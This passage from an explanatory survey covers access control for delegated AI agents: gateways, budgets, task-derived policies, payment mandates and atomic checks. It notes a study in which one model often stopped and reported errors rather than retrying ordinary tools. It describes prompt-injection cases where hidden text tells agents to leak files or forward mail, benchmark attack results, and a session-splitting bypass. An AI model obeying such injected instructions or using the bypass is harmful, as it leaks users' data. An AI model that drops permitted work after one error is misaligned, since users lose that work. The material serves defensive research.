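|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | complaints, contracts, payroll, mail | read, read confidential, write, delete, send outside | public, internal, confidential, restricted | none |
| Orchestrator's role | complaints, contracts, mail | read, read confidential, write, send outside | public, internal, confidential | read confidential + send outside |
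| **Orchestrator's scope** | complaints, contracts, mail | read, read confidential, write, send outside | public, internal, confidential | read confidential + send outside |
| Sub-agent's role | complaints, mail, calendar | read, read confidential, delete, send outside | public, internal, confidential, restricted | delete + send outside |
| **Sub-agent's scope** | complaints, mail | read, read confidential, send outside | public, internal, confidential | read confidential + send outside; delete + send outside |

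The sub-agent's role includes the calendar and deletion, but the orchestrator had neither, so the sub-agent gets neither. The same rule would have stopped the search-only travel assistant from getting a booking agent to buy a ticket. Prohibitions pass down the chain and no agent can remove them. The ban on deleting and sending has no effect here, since the sub-agent can't delete anything.

The gateway computes these scopes itself and keeps them in a signed record, along with the chain of agents.

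### Allowed separately, prohibited together

The sub-agent opens a confidential complaint. The gateway allows this and adds "read confidential" to the session's history. The complaint contains a hidden instruction to mail the file to an outside address, and the sub-agent tries to obey. Sending the message would complete a prohibited pair of actions, so the gateway blocks it. An ordinary OAuth token with both scopes would have let the message through.

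The order of the two actions does not matter. If the sub-agent had first sent a customer an acknowledgement, it could not have opened a confidential file for the rest of the session. Nor could it have passed the second action to another agent, because the whole chain shares one history.

An attacker could avoid every prohibited pair by having an agent read a file, write its contents into another document and then send that document in an internal message. Muruaga therefore also allows sequences of three or more action types to be prohibited. Order does matter for these sequences, and the prohibition still applies if the agent does other things in between.

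Rules against combining access to certain files or roles are older than AI agents. The Brewer–Nash model, also called the Chinese Wall, stops a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's. Some role-based systems stop a person from using two conflicting roles in one session. Muruaga points out that these rules apply to files and roles, and don't follow a task when one agent passes it to another.

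### The six checks

The gateway allows an action only if all six of these hold:

1. **Identity:** the program making the request belongs to the session's chain of principals.
2. **Scope:** the resource, action type and data class are within the agent's scope, the action completes no prohibited combination, and the remaining budget covers it.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse one from another session.
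4. **Approval:** if the action scores above a threshold for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity, someone has approved it. The approval works once and only for that exact action, including its details.
5. **Evidence:** the log is available, and the gateway has recorded the action before it happens.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

In the earlier notation, this is a version of Adm(s, a) in which s includes the chain, scope, history, budget, approvals and declared intent. The gateway refuses if information is missing, so a log outage would stop every agent.

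The declared intent includes a written objective, but the gateway enforces the accompanying lists of permitted resources, permitted actions and anything the agent must not touch. The intent must fall within the existing scope. For example, Dana could limit the session to complaint 318, even though the sub-agent's role covers all complaints. An organisation can log actions that don't fit the intent at first and start blocking them later.

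### When the task needs both actions

Dana's customers are outside the company and some of their complaints are confidential, so answering them requires the combination the gateway blocks. Muruaga lets the declared intent lift the ban on a pair of action types if it explicitly authorises both. Dana has to declare her intent before the session starts, so a hidden instruction can't lift the ban later. But once she has lifted the ban, it no longer protects her from a message that leaks the file.

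She could instead use one session to read the complaint and draft a reply, and another to send it. The gateway would allow this because the history restarts with each session. An attacker could use the same method. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants designed to get past the system, and only splitting the work between sessions succeeded. An agent that keeps notes in files between sessions, as those in Agents of Chaos did, could easily carry confidential text from one session to the next.

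*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) bases its prohibited combination on properties of the session instead of action types. It follows the Agents Rule of Two, under which a session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. Under this rule, Dana's agent could send outside mail after reading a confidential file that a trusted colleague wrote, but not if it had also read a customer's letter.

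The session keeps the properties even after the agent loses the access that introduced them, because the model may still have the text in its context. In one example, a hidden instruction in a public software project tells a coding agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories. The system blocks it from publishing anything, both during that access and after it ends. The example comes from a simulation with illustrative numbers, so it explains the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

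Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. A new session doesn't help if it picks up the same properties. Someone has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the material before another session uses it.

### Budgets and the maximum damage

Muruaga adds six budgets that the agents can't raise. They limit how many times agents may pass the task on, how much damage they may risk in total, how many irreversible actions they may take, how sensitive the data may be, how far they may combine domains, and how much computing they may use. In one test, the gateway blocked a third transfer because the budget allowed two.

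The damage budget relies on a score between 0 and 1 for each resource, which Muruaga calls its blast radius. By default, the number of people or systems affected counts for 40% of the score, irreversibility for 40% and sensitivity for 20%. A calendar entry might score 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, an outside email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

The resources an agent can still affect are then:

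BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_used(pᵢ)}

Here β_max is the agent's damage ceiling and β_used is the amount the chain has already used. Muruaga proves that this set can't grow from one agent to the next. The first part, R(S(pᵢ)), can't grow because each agent's resources are intersected with its parent's. The second part can't grow either, because the ceiling never rises and each agent inherits the amount its parent has used.

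By default, each delegation step reduces the ceiling to 70% of its previous value. If Dana starts with 1.0, the orchestrator gets 0.7 and the sub-agent 0.49. If the orchestrator has already changed a calendar entry, the sub-agent has 0.35 left and can't edit a shared document. With these numbers, no delegated agent could touch the production database, but none could send an outside email either. Dana's company would need a smaller reduction or different scores before its agents could answer complaints.

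The theorem guarantees only that an agent's reach is no greater than its parent's, which could still be large. The scores depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. The theorem also covers only a single chain of agents, so a limit that several agents share needs a common record. As with Kodathala's gateway, the agents must have no other route to the tools.

### Testing with a compromised model

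Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances. The most informative come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack accounts and hides attackers' instructions in the data. A careful model ignores many of these instructions, which would make any safeguard look better than it is. Muruaga therefore waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call directly, so the gateway had to stop it without the model's help.

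This assumption is pessimistic but reasonable. Muruaga cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models obeyed a hidden instruction at least occasionally.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo, range across four domains) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
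| Stealing data (InjecAgent, 544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent, 510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

The AgentDojo figures without the gateway are below 100% because some attacks failed for other reasons, such as the agent not yet having the data. InjecAgent is another benchmark of hidden instructions. Muruaga ran it without a live model and checked only whether the gateway would block each attacking call.

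The protection against theft is impressive, but Muruaga set up the rules separately for each domain and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. The gateway achieved its zeros with a good list of prohibited combinations, and the tests didn't measure how often an ordinary company would write one. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and nobody has reported results from real use. The tests also inserted the attack at a fixed point, whereas an attacker could spread it over many steps.

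The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. With simulated approval, completion fell from 96.2% to 86.7% on office tasks and from 68.8% to 58.8% on banking tasks, while travel tasks were unaffected. The checks were fast, with 99% taking less than a quarter of a millisecond on an idle laptop, not counting network delays.

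### What still got through

Of the 609 AgentDojo attacks, 18 succeeded. Fourteen of these had the same action type as the user's task; 12 were calendar entries and two were changes to scheduled payments. When a user asks for a meeting, for example, the agent needs permission to write to the calendar, and that permission also allows an attacker's calendar entry.

The gateway checks action types and resources but not most of the details, such as the amount of a payment or the text of a message. That also explains the 60.4% in the table, because each of those attacks needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope. In the message to Bob, sending to either recipient is the same action type, so the gateway could stop the message only if its rules treated each recipient as a separate resource or if the message needed approval. Muruaga leaves it to other software to check the details.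 Wang's facts about who owns a destination and whether it is public would supply some of the missing information.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but don't by default check whether a particular call with particular arguments is authorised.

More precise action types would help, but they would take more work. Each tool has exactly one type in Muruaga's design, so separating "read" from "read confidential" in Dana's case would require two reading tools. Tools can also be mislabeled. In a third benchmark, 60 of 400 attacking tools got through because they were labeled as writing data when they sent it out.

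The other four successful AgentDojo attacks deleted files, which the gateway allowed because its list of prohibited pairs did not include reading and deleting. Muruaga's second theorem is that no permitted sequence can produce a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, the list includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. This holds because the gateway would refuse whichever action in the pair came second. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in the InjecAgent test, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%.

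The theorem also requires the gateway to decide on one action at a time. Otherwise one agent could read while another sends, and neither decision would take account of the other.

### Who writes the limits

In Muruaga's design, a security team writes the prohibited combinations once for each domain. The team sorts tools into action types, lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, finds the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each, and checks that the rules cover them all. The tested domains needed three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences, which is manageable.

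But the check can only cover outcomes that somebody thought of. The office rules scored 100% for coverage, yet the four deletions still succeeded. Adding the missing pair would have stopped them, but would also have hindered an agent asked to find and delete old drafts.

Roles also take little work to write, because one scope covers everyone who does the same job. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open-source project on agent identity, describes a similar system in current use. Administrators list the tools an agent may call by name, such as `gmail_find_email`, and mark those that need approval. AGNTCY calls this standing authority because it doesn't change from task to task, so an agent with permission to search mail can search for anything.

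Authority tied to a task would be narrower, but software can't enforce it from a description of the task alone. AGNTCY points out that an objective written as prose helps a person decide whether to approve a request, but a service can't check a tool call against it. Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, has no field for naming the operation that one agent wants from another. AGNTCY proposes adding one, with the rule that naming an operation may only narrow what the sender could already do.

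Other designs record the task itself. The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes *task based authorization*, in which a task is a principal with its own permissions and an application checks both the user and the task. The IETF's *OAuth Mission*, a July 2026 draft, would make the approved task a revocable object in OAuth. The draft recommends using this alone only for low-risk work, because the mechanism doesn't evaluate individual actions.

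In both cases somebody still has to write the limits. In its tests, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) supplied a list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not add to it. That works for a fixed set of tasks, but few people would fill in such a list each time they ask an assistant for something.

### Policies derived from the task

A language model can write the list instead. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which one model writes a policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it. The model receives the request and some trusted facts, such as file names and email addresses, but not the contents of emails or files, so instructions hidden there can't influence the policy.

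In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it prohibits deleting mail. This is much narrower than a general permission to send mail, but it would still allow a message to the wrong colleague.

An agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 office tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever its urgent emails said.

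That exception is hard to avoid. If Alice says "do what my manager's email asks", the permissions the agent needs depend on an email that the policy writer must not read. *The Agent Clicks Approve* had the same problem when it took limits only from the user's words. If the user told the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, the external check allowed nothing, whether the address in the guide was hostile or legitimate.

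Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model that writes the policy proposes adding those tools. This expands the agent's authority, so it needs approval.
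3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and the policy now allows messages only to that name. This narrows its authority, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the policy writer, it will propose adding outgoing mail. That is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The model proposes each policy change, but a solver (a program that settles questions of formal logic) decides whether the change expands the agent's authority. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). An attacker who controls the model therefore can't expand the agent's authority unnoticed.

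Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Those tests approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the model writing sensible policies, not from the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of changes needed approval, few enough that people might read them. The remaining risk is a first policy that is too broad, since later checks start from what it allows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a mistaken approval can give the agent too much authority.

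Progent also checks the details of each call, which Muruaga's gateway mostly doesn't. Muruaga compared the two on AgentDojo, using an earlier version of Progent with rules written by hand. Both blocked every attack, and Progent completed slightly more of the office tasks, 88.5% against 86.7%. A rule that names the right recipient can prevent many leaks without tracking the session's history. The history matters more when the right recipients can't be known in advance.

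Some systems put the model in the service that issues tokens. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025), the authorization server compares the task with the scopes an agent requests and grants only those that fit. The matching became less reliable as tasks needed more scopes. CAPMAS had a similar problem and granted many permissions that the task did not need.

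Even a perfect match can be too broad if the available scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another account. No fixed scope can express that amount, because it depends on the balance. The paper proposes treating the task itself as the authorisation, so that a service accepts only the calls the task would produce. If the balance were $4,000, the bank would accept a transfer of $1,000 and refuse one of $1,500. This is the most precise limit among the proposals here, and it works best for requests this exact. Surapani and colleagues give "triage these tickets" as a more typical instruction, and it names no operations or recipients.

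### Choosing a plan that needs less

Another way to limit authority is to change the agent's plan. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out the least authority that a proposed plan requires, and keeps language models out of the part that confines the agent. But a plan can need every permission it requests and still be more intrusive than necessary, as Zhou and Zhang's two ways of writing a report showed.

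There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found a task in Microsoft's programming interface that either of two permissions would cover. Neither includes everything the other allows, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege level. Suppose one permission covers every file in a single folder and another covers only spreadsheets, but in all folders. Which is smaller depends on what the owner wants to protect, and a solver can't determine that from the task.

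An agent could at least consider the cost of authority when it plans. In the elastic proposal, an agent pays for extra access by the minute from a limited budget, and the system shows it the price. A coding agent that reads the code, asks for write access only when it has a fix, and then gives up both permissions spends 93 units. Asking for read and write access at the start and keeping both for 20 minutes would cost 240.

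Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this idea on eight models. Each of 544 scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the normal staff system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call worked. The researchers then labelled each tool's description with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10.

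The table shows five of the models. "Too early" means the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. "Safe" means it finished the task without using a powerful tool.

| Model | Too early, no labels | Too early, labels | Safe, no labels | Safe, labels | Safe, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
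| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5 tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool anyway. When the prompt also told it to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level, it called the first tool again, and the call succeeded. Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the content of the labels mattered.

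Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without labels. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is right if the alternative is bypassing a company's safeguards, but here a second attempt would have been enough. The instruction worked better for this model without the labels, raising safe completion to 30.0%.

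Training may produce better habits than labels do. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a main agent to give its sub-agents narrower access. In one task, the agent had to decide whether satellite images justified a reported boundary change, and it divided the work among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each one only the tools and files for its own part, and the agents still completed the task. This is one illustrative case, and a model that usually requests less access can still request too much after a hidden instruction or an unexpected error.

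## Payment mandates: authority for one purchase

A purchase is easier to limit in advance than most agent tasks because the seller can state the exact goods and price before payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) limits a purchase by tying the authority to pay to terms the seller has signed. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for its work on passkeys.

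According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so every language model in a transaction must be treated as a possible attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. The agent therefore has to present a mandate, a signed statement of what it may buy or pay, for ordinary software to check.

### What the mandates contain

A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate shows the payment companies how much they may pay and to whom. Each has a closed form, for one exact purchase, and an open form, which lets the agent choose within set limits.

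| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | The user, or the agent if the user is absent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method | The user, or the agent if the user is absent | Wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants; the agent's public key | The user | Merchant |
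| Open Payment | Limits such as a maximum amount and permitted payees; the agent's public key | The user | Wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

The hash links the two closed mandates to each other and to the merchant's terms:

h = SHA-256(checkout signed by the merchant)

Both mandates contain h. If anyone changes the price or swaps the goods, the new checkout has a different hash and neither mandate matches it. For the same reason, a thief who steals a Payment Mandate can't use it to pay for another cart.

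"The user" in the table covers two signing models. In one, the user has a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank and signs with a key tied to that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the user the terms, then signs with its own key. The second model is simpler to set up, but the merchant has only the company's word that the user agreed.

In both models, the user approves the terms on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits a language model from running this surface.

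### One purchase, with Alice present and absent

AP2's documentation uses a pair of gold trainers costing $199 as its example. If Alice is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. Alice asks her agent for the shoes. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the shoes, the price and its shipping and returns policies.
2. The agent chooses a card from Alice's wallet and drafts the two closed mandates.
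3. The trusted surface shows her the terms. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the hash matches its current checkout and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
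7. The processor signs a payment receipt and the merchant signs a checkout receipt. Each contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

Now suppose Alice wants the shoes as soon as they go on sale but can't wait around for the sale. She approves two open mandates that specify the shoes, the merchant, a maximum of $200 and her agent's public key. In the example, the mandates last an hour.

When the shoes appear, the merchant signs a checkout for $199. The agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on. The wallet checks that Alice authorised this agent's key, that this key signed the closed mandate, and that $199 is within the limit. The merchant makes the corresponding checks on the goods. Payment and receipts then follow as before.

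A merchant or wallet that does not recognise one of Alice's limits must reject the mandate, and can ask that she approve the final cart herself.

### What the records prove afterwards

If Alice later disputes the charge, the merchant can show that a valid mandate covered these goods at this price. If she was absent during the purchase, the merchant can also show the limits she had set on the goods.

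If her bank received the Payment Mandate, it can confirm the amount, the payee and the card, but not what she bought, because its copy contains only the hash of the checkout. The merchant or the agent would have to supply the Checkout Mandate, which the bank could then check against the hash. AP2 does not yet set rules for keeping these records. If the merchant and the agent had both deleted their copies, nobody could recover the list of goods from the hash.

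A court with both mandates and both receipts could reconstruct the whole transaction, including the returns policy that applied. But if Alice was absent, her signature proves only that she approved the limits. If the agent's provider signed for her, the main evidence against her comes from a company that might be at fault. The mandates also don't record whether she understood what was on the screen or whether the shoes arrived. They provide evidence for existing dispute procedures but don't determine who bears the loss.

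### Replay and the wrong context

Agents often retry a request when they get no answer, and may run several tasks at once, so a mandate can arrive twice. An attacker can also copy a mandate from a log and send it somewhere else, and in both cases the signature is still genuine.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem at eBay using the first version of AP2. They placed a verifier between the agents and the merchant. After checking the signature and age of a mandate, it recomputes a second hash from the request:

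H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The symbol ‖ means joining the values. If H differs from the value in the signed mandate, someone is using the mandate in the wrong context. The verifier then looks up the mandate's nonce, a number that works only once, and records it as used in the same step, so if two copies arrive together, only one can succeed.

In simulated attacks, the full design blocked every misuse, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry blocked none. The simpler verifier had no check that could have caught these attacks, so the separate tests of each part are more useful. Enforcing single use alone stopped a mandate from working twice in the same context but let an attacker redirect it to another. The context check alone prevented redirection but let a mandate be reused in the same context.

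At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds. Checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, took roughly 2.5 milliseconds of that, so the extra protection added little more than a millisecond. The stored nonces took up about 12 megabytes in the ten-second test. Continuous traffic with the design's usual 60-second window would need about six times as much, which is still very little.

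Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay, but an agent acting in Alice's absence can still sign more than one closed mandate under the same open one. If it signs for two different carts, each mandate has its own hash and nonce, so a check for reused mandates won't flag either one.

AP2 forbids the agent to sign a mandate that overlaps an earlier one unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Wallets and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The documentation assigns the agent's duty to its "non-deterministic portion", which would be the language model. This is probably a mistake, because the documentation elsewhere suggests that ordinary code check each mandate before the agent signs it. Even so, a malicious agent provider could remove that code.

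### One item and two agents

Zhou and Zhang give a simple case in which every agent obeys its limit but the user still gets more than they authorized. An agent with permission to buy one item hands the job to two sub-agents and allows each of them to buy one, so they buy two in total.

The reservation they suggest for shared limits prevents this only if checking the allowance and reserving it are a single step:

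| Moment | Check first, update later | Check and reserve together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A sees one item left | Agent A reserves the item, leaving none |
| 2 | Agent B sees one item left | Agent B finds none left and stops |
| 3 | A buys, and the record falls to zero | A buys |
| 4 | B buys on the strength of what it saw earlier | |
| Items bought | 2 | 1 |

AP2 has a budget limit for repeated purchases, such as $1,000 in total, which would cap the hotel agent's spending. But under AP2's rule, the wallet compares each new payment with the running total and adds it after approval. A wallet that followed this literally could approve two payments before recording either, and together they could exceed the limit. If Alice's agents used two wallets, the wallets would also need to share a record of payments.

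Retries can also use up an allowance twice. If the agent gets no reply, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Databases and payment systems have long handled this by giving every attempt at the same purchase one identifier, so the seller can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, such as by splitting the order or trying another tool, and the new request would not carry the old identifier. They recommend keeping the allowance reserved until the outcome of the first request is known. This is the safe choice, but Alice may miss out on the shoes while she waits.

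### Checking an organisation's record first

An AP2 mandate shows that Alice authorised a payment. If she is spending her employer's money, the seller may also need to know whether the employer allows it. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe the Authority Protocol, a system that checks this before each payment. They work for ChainIT, the company developing it.

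In their example, a company called Acme keeps a versioned record of who may spend what. Jane, the finance director, can approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent then receives an invoice for $3,800:

1. The agent writes out the payment in a fixed format, including the payee, the destination account and the amount. The system computes a hash of it.
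2. Rule-checking software compares the payment with Jane's grant and the current version of Acme's record. It also checks outside evidence, such as sanctions screening.
3. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance.
4. The system issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within minutes at most.
5. Software in front of the bank recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction. If it matches, the software marks the credential as used and submits the payment.

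Later, two invoices for $4,000 each arrive at the same time, when $5,000 of the month's allowance remains. The ledger processes them one at a time, so one succeeds and the other fails.

For a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, Jane and the second approver both have to approve the same hash. If someone changes the bank account after Jane approves, the hash changes and her approval no longer counts. This would stop a common fraud in which a criminal replaces a supplier's account details, provided the change comes after the approval. Approving this payment does not raise the agent's limit.

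The design combines several protections that AP2 either lacks or leaves to others, but Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of it. Banks and card networks do not generally accept its credentials, so Acme would have to put the checking software in front of each of them and make sure the agent had no other way to pay. Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that an authorised person can still approve a fraudulent invoice.

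### Misleading the agent before it signs

AP2 has a similar weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one of the five system designs it considers. The researchers built a test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

One of the eight attacks poisons what the agent reads before anyone signs. A false product description or tool result could lead the agent to draft a mandate with a substituted item, a hidden charge or a longer list of permitted merchants. If Alice approves it, every later check succeeds. The same attack can do less if she has already signed an accurate open mandate, because the agent may choose badly but only among the goods, sellers and prices she allowed.

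Some designs make this worse. If the buyer's and the merchant's agents use the same tool server, an attacker who controls that server can influence both sides of the sale. In an online marketplace, Alice's mandate may name only the marketplace, even though another company sets the price and ships the goods, so the signed records might not identify that company in a dispute.

### Other payment protocols and actual use

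Blackburn and colleagues describe two other industry protocols, which deal with different parts of a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates an agent to a merchant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how an agent checks out. AP2 relies on other systems to decide which agents to trust and to handle the details of the checkout. A merchant could want all three functions.

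There is little evidence that people use AP2 for real purchases. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* reported that Google was working with more than 60 companies on it at launch, but these partnerships don't show that anyone is paying with it. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment was available. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment companies, and its documentation describes fully delegated purchases as a near-future use.

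The industry is still deciding on its standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing AP2, according to *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (Help Net Security, 2026). EMVCo, the technical body for payment card specifications, has published a draft framework for comment. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts to make the protocols work together. Interoperability may matter more to merchants than which protocol is best, since *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

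### Why payments suit this method

AP2's designers suggest that mandates could eventually authorise other kinds of action. To add a new type of limit, someone has to define its fields and write an algorithm that checks whether an action meets it. This is fairly easy for a payment, because the price is a number and the item usually has a product code. The merchant also has a reason to sign the terms, because it wants to be paid.

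Some other actions have these features. A mandate for the message to Alice could contain her address and a hash of the summary, and the mail service would then refuse to send it to Bob. A mandate to delete a storage volume, as in the PocketOS case, could include the volume's ID and whether it held production data.

But nobody can write a reliable algorithm for deciding whether a reply to a complaint is fair, or list in advance every file a research agent will need. Users asked to approve each file would start approving by reflex, and a mandate broad enough to avoid those requests would differ little from an ordinary role. Many tasks inside a company also have no outside party to sign the terms.

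Mistakes with money are also easier to contain than leaked files. A $200 limit on a single purchase caps the direct loss, and card networks had procedures for disputed charges long before agents existed. The harm from a leaked file has no preset limit, and the owner can't undo the leak.

Even a purchase may not fit entirely into the fields. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are simple to check, but version 0.2 has no limit for closeness to the stage, so someone has to turn that requirement into a list of acceptable seats before Alice leaves.

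## Atomic decisions and revocation: whether permission still holds when the action happens

A wallet can check Alice's payment mandate, find it valid, and still make a payment she no longer wants if she withdraws the mandate just after the check. The same thing can happen with any check that finishes before the action does. Fernandez, who defines admissibility by the state at the moment an action takes effect, argues that the system has to decide and act in a single step, and that better rules can't fix the problem.

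### The file that another process locked

In Fernandez's example, an agent may write to a file only if the file is unlocked and the agent is within its quota. The write can still go wrong:

1. The agent asks to write to the file. The file is unlocked, so the policy check answers "allow" and the system records the answer.
2. Another process locks the file.
3. The system acts on the recorded answer and writes to the locked file.

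The check was correct for the state at the time, and a more detailed rule applied to that state would have produced the same result. A second check just before the write would shorten the time between checking and writing, but the other process could still lock the file in that interval.

Fernandez calls a system split if it decides and acts in separate steps. An atomic system decides and acts in a single step, during which nothing else can change the state. If the file is locked before the write, the atomic system refuses the write. Otherwise, the write happens while the file is still unlocked.

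### The theorem and its proof

Fernandez proves that every split system has at least one possible run in which it carries out an inadmissible action, while an atomic system with the same rules has none. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Permission depends on the state. The system allows some action, and some outside event can lead to a state where an action is inadmissible.
- Outside events can occur at any point between the decision and the action, and the system can't prevent, delay or reorder them.
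- The check sees only the current state and can't predict later events.

The proof constructs a run that goes wrong:

s → decide on a → s → event e → s\* → perform a → T(s\*, a)

In state s, Adm(s, a) is true, so the system records "allow". Then event e changes the state to s\*, where Adm(s\*, a) is false. The system relies on the recorded answer and performs a, which produces the state T(s\*, a). In an atomic system, e can only come before or after the whole step of checking and acting, and neither order produces an inadmissible action.

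The first assumption is slightly too weak for the proof, which needs a single action that is admissible before the event and inadmissible after it. As written, the assumption would also hold if the system allowed one action and the event affected a different one. Writing to the file meets the stronger condition, as would some action in almost any real system.

If a relevant fact can change between the decision and the action, no policy, however detailed, can guarantee that every executed action was admissible.

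### Asking a supervisor

Fernandez's model allows a third answer, "escalate", which suspends the action until a supervisor decides. Suppose the agent's file write goes to Dana at noon. By the time she approves it at two o'clock, the noon check is out of date. Even if the system checks again when she clicks "approve", another process can lock the file before the write. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the final check and the action form one atomic step. The proof applies the main theorem again, with the supervisor's decision in place of the first policy check.

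Human approval can stretch the gap from milliseconds to hours. One solution is to include Dana's approval in the final check. Suppose she approves a change to version 7 of the file. In a single step, the storage system confirms that the file is still version 7, that nobody has locked it and that her approval still stands, and writes the change. If a colleague has saved version 8 in the meantime, the write fails and Dana has to review the change again. The version check also catches edits that no rule mentions, such as a new paragraph that would have changed her mind.

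### How much the theorem adds

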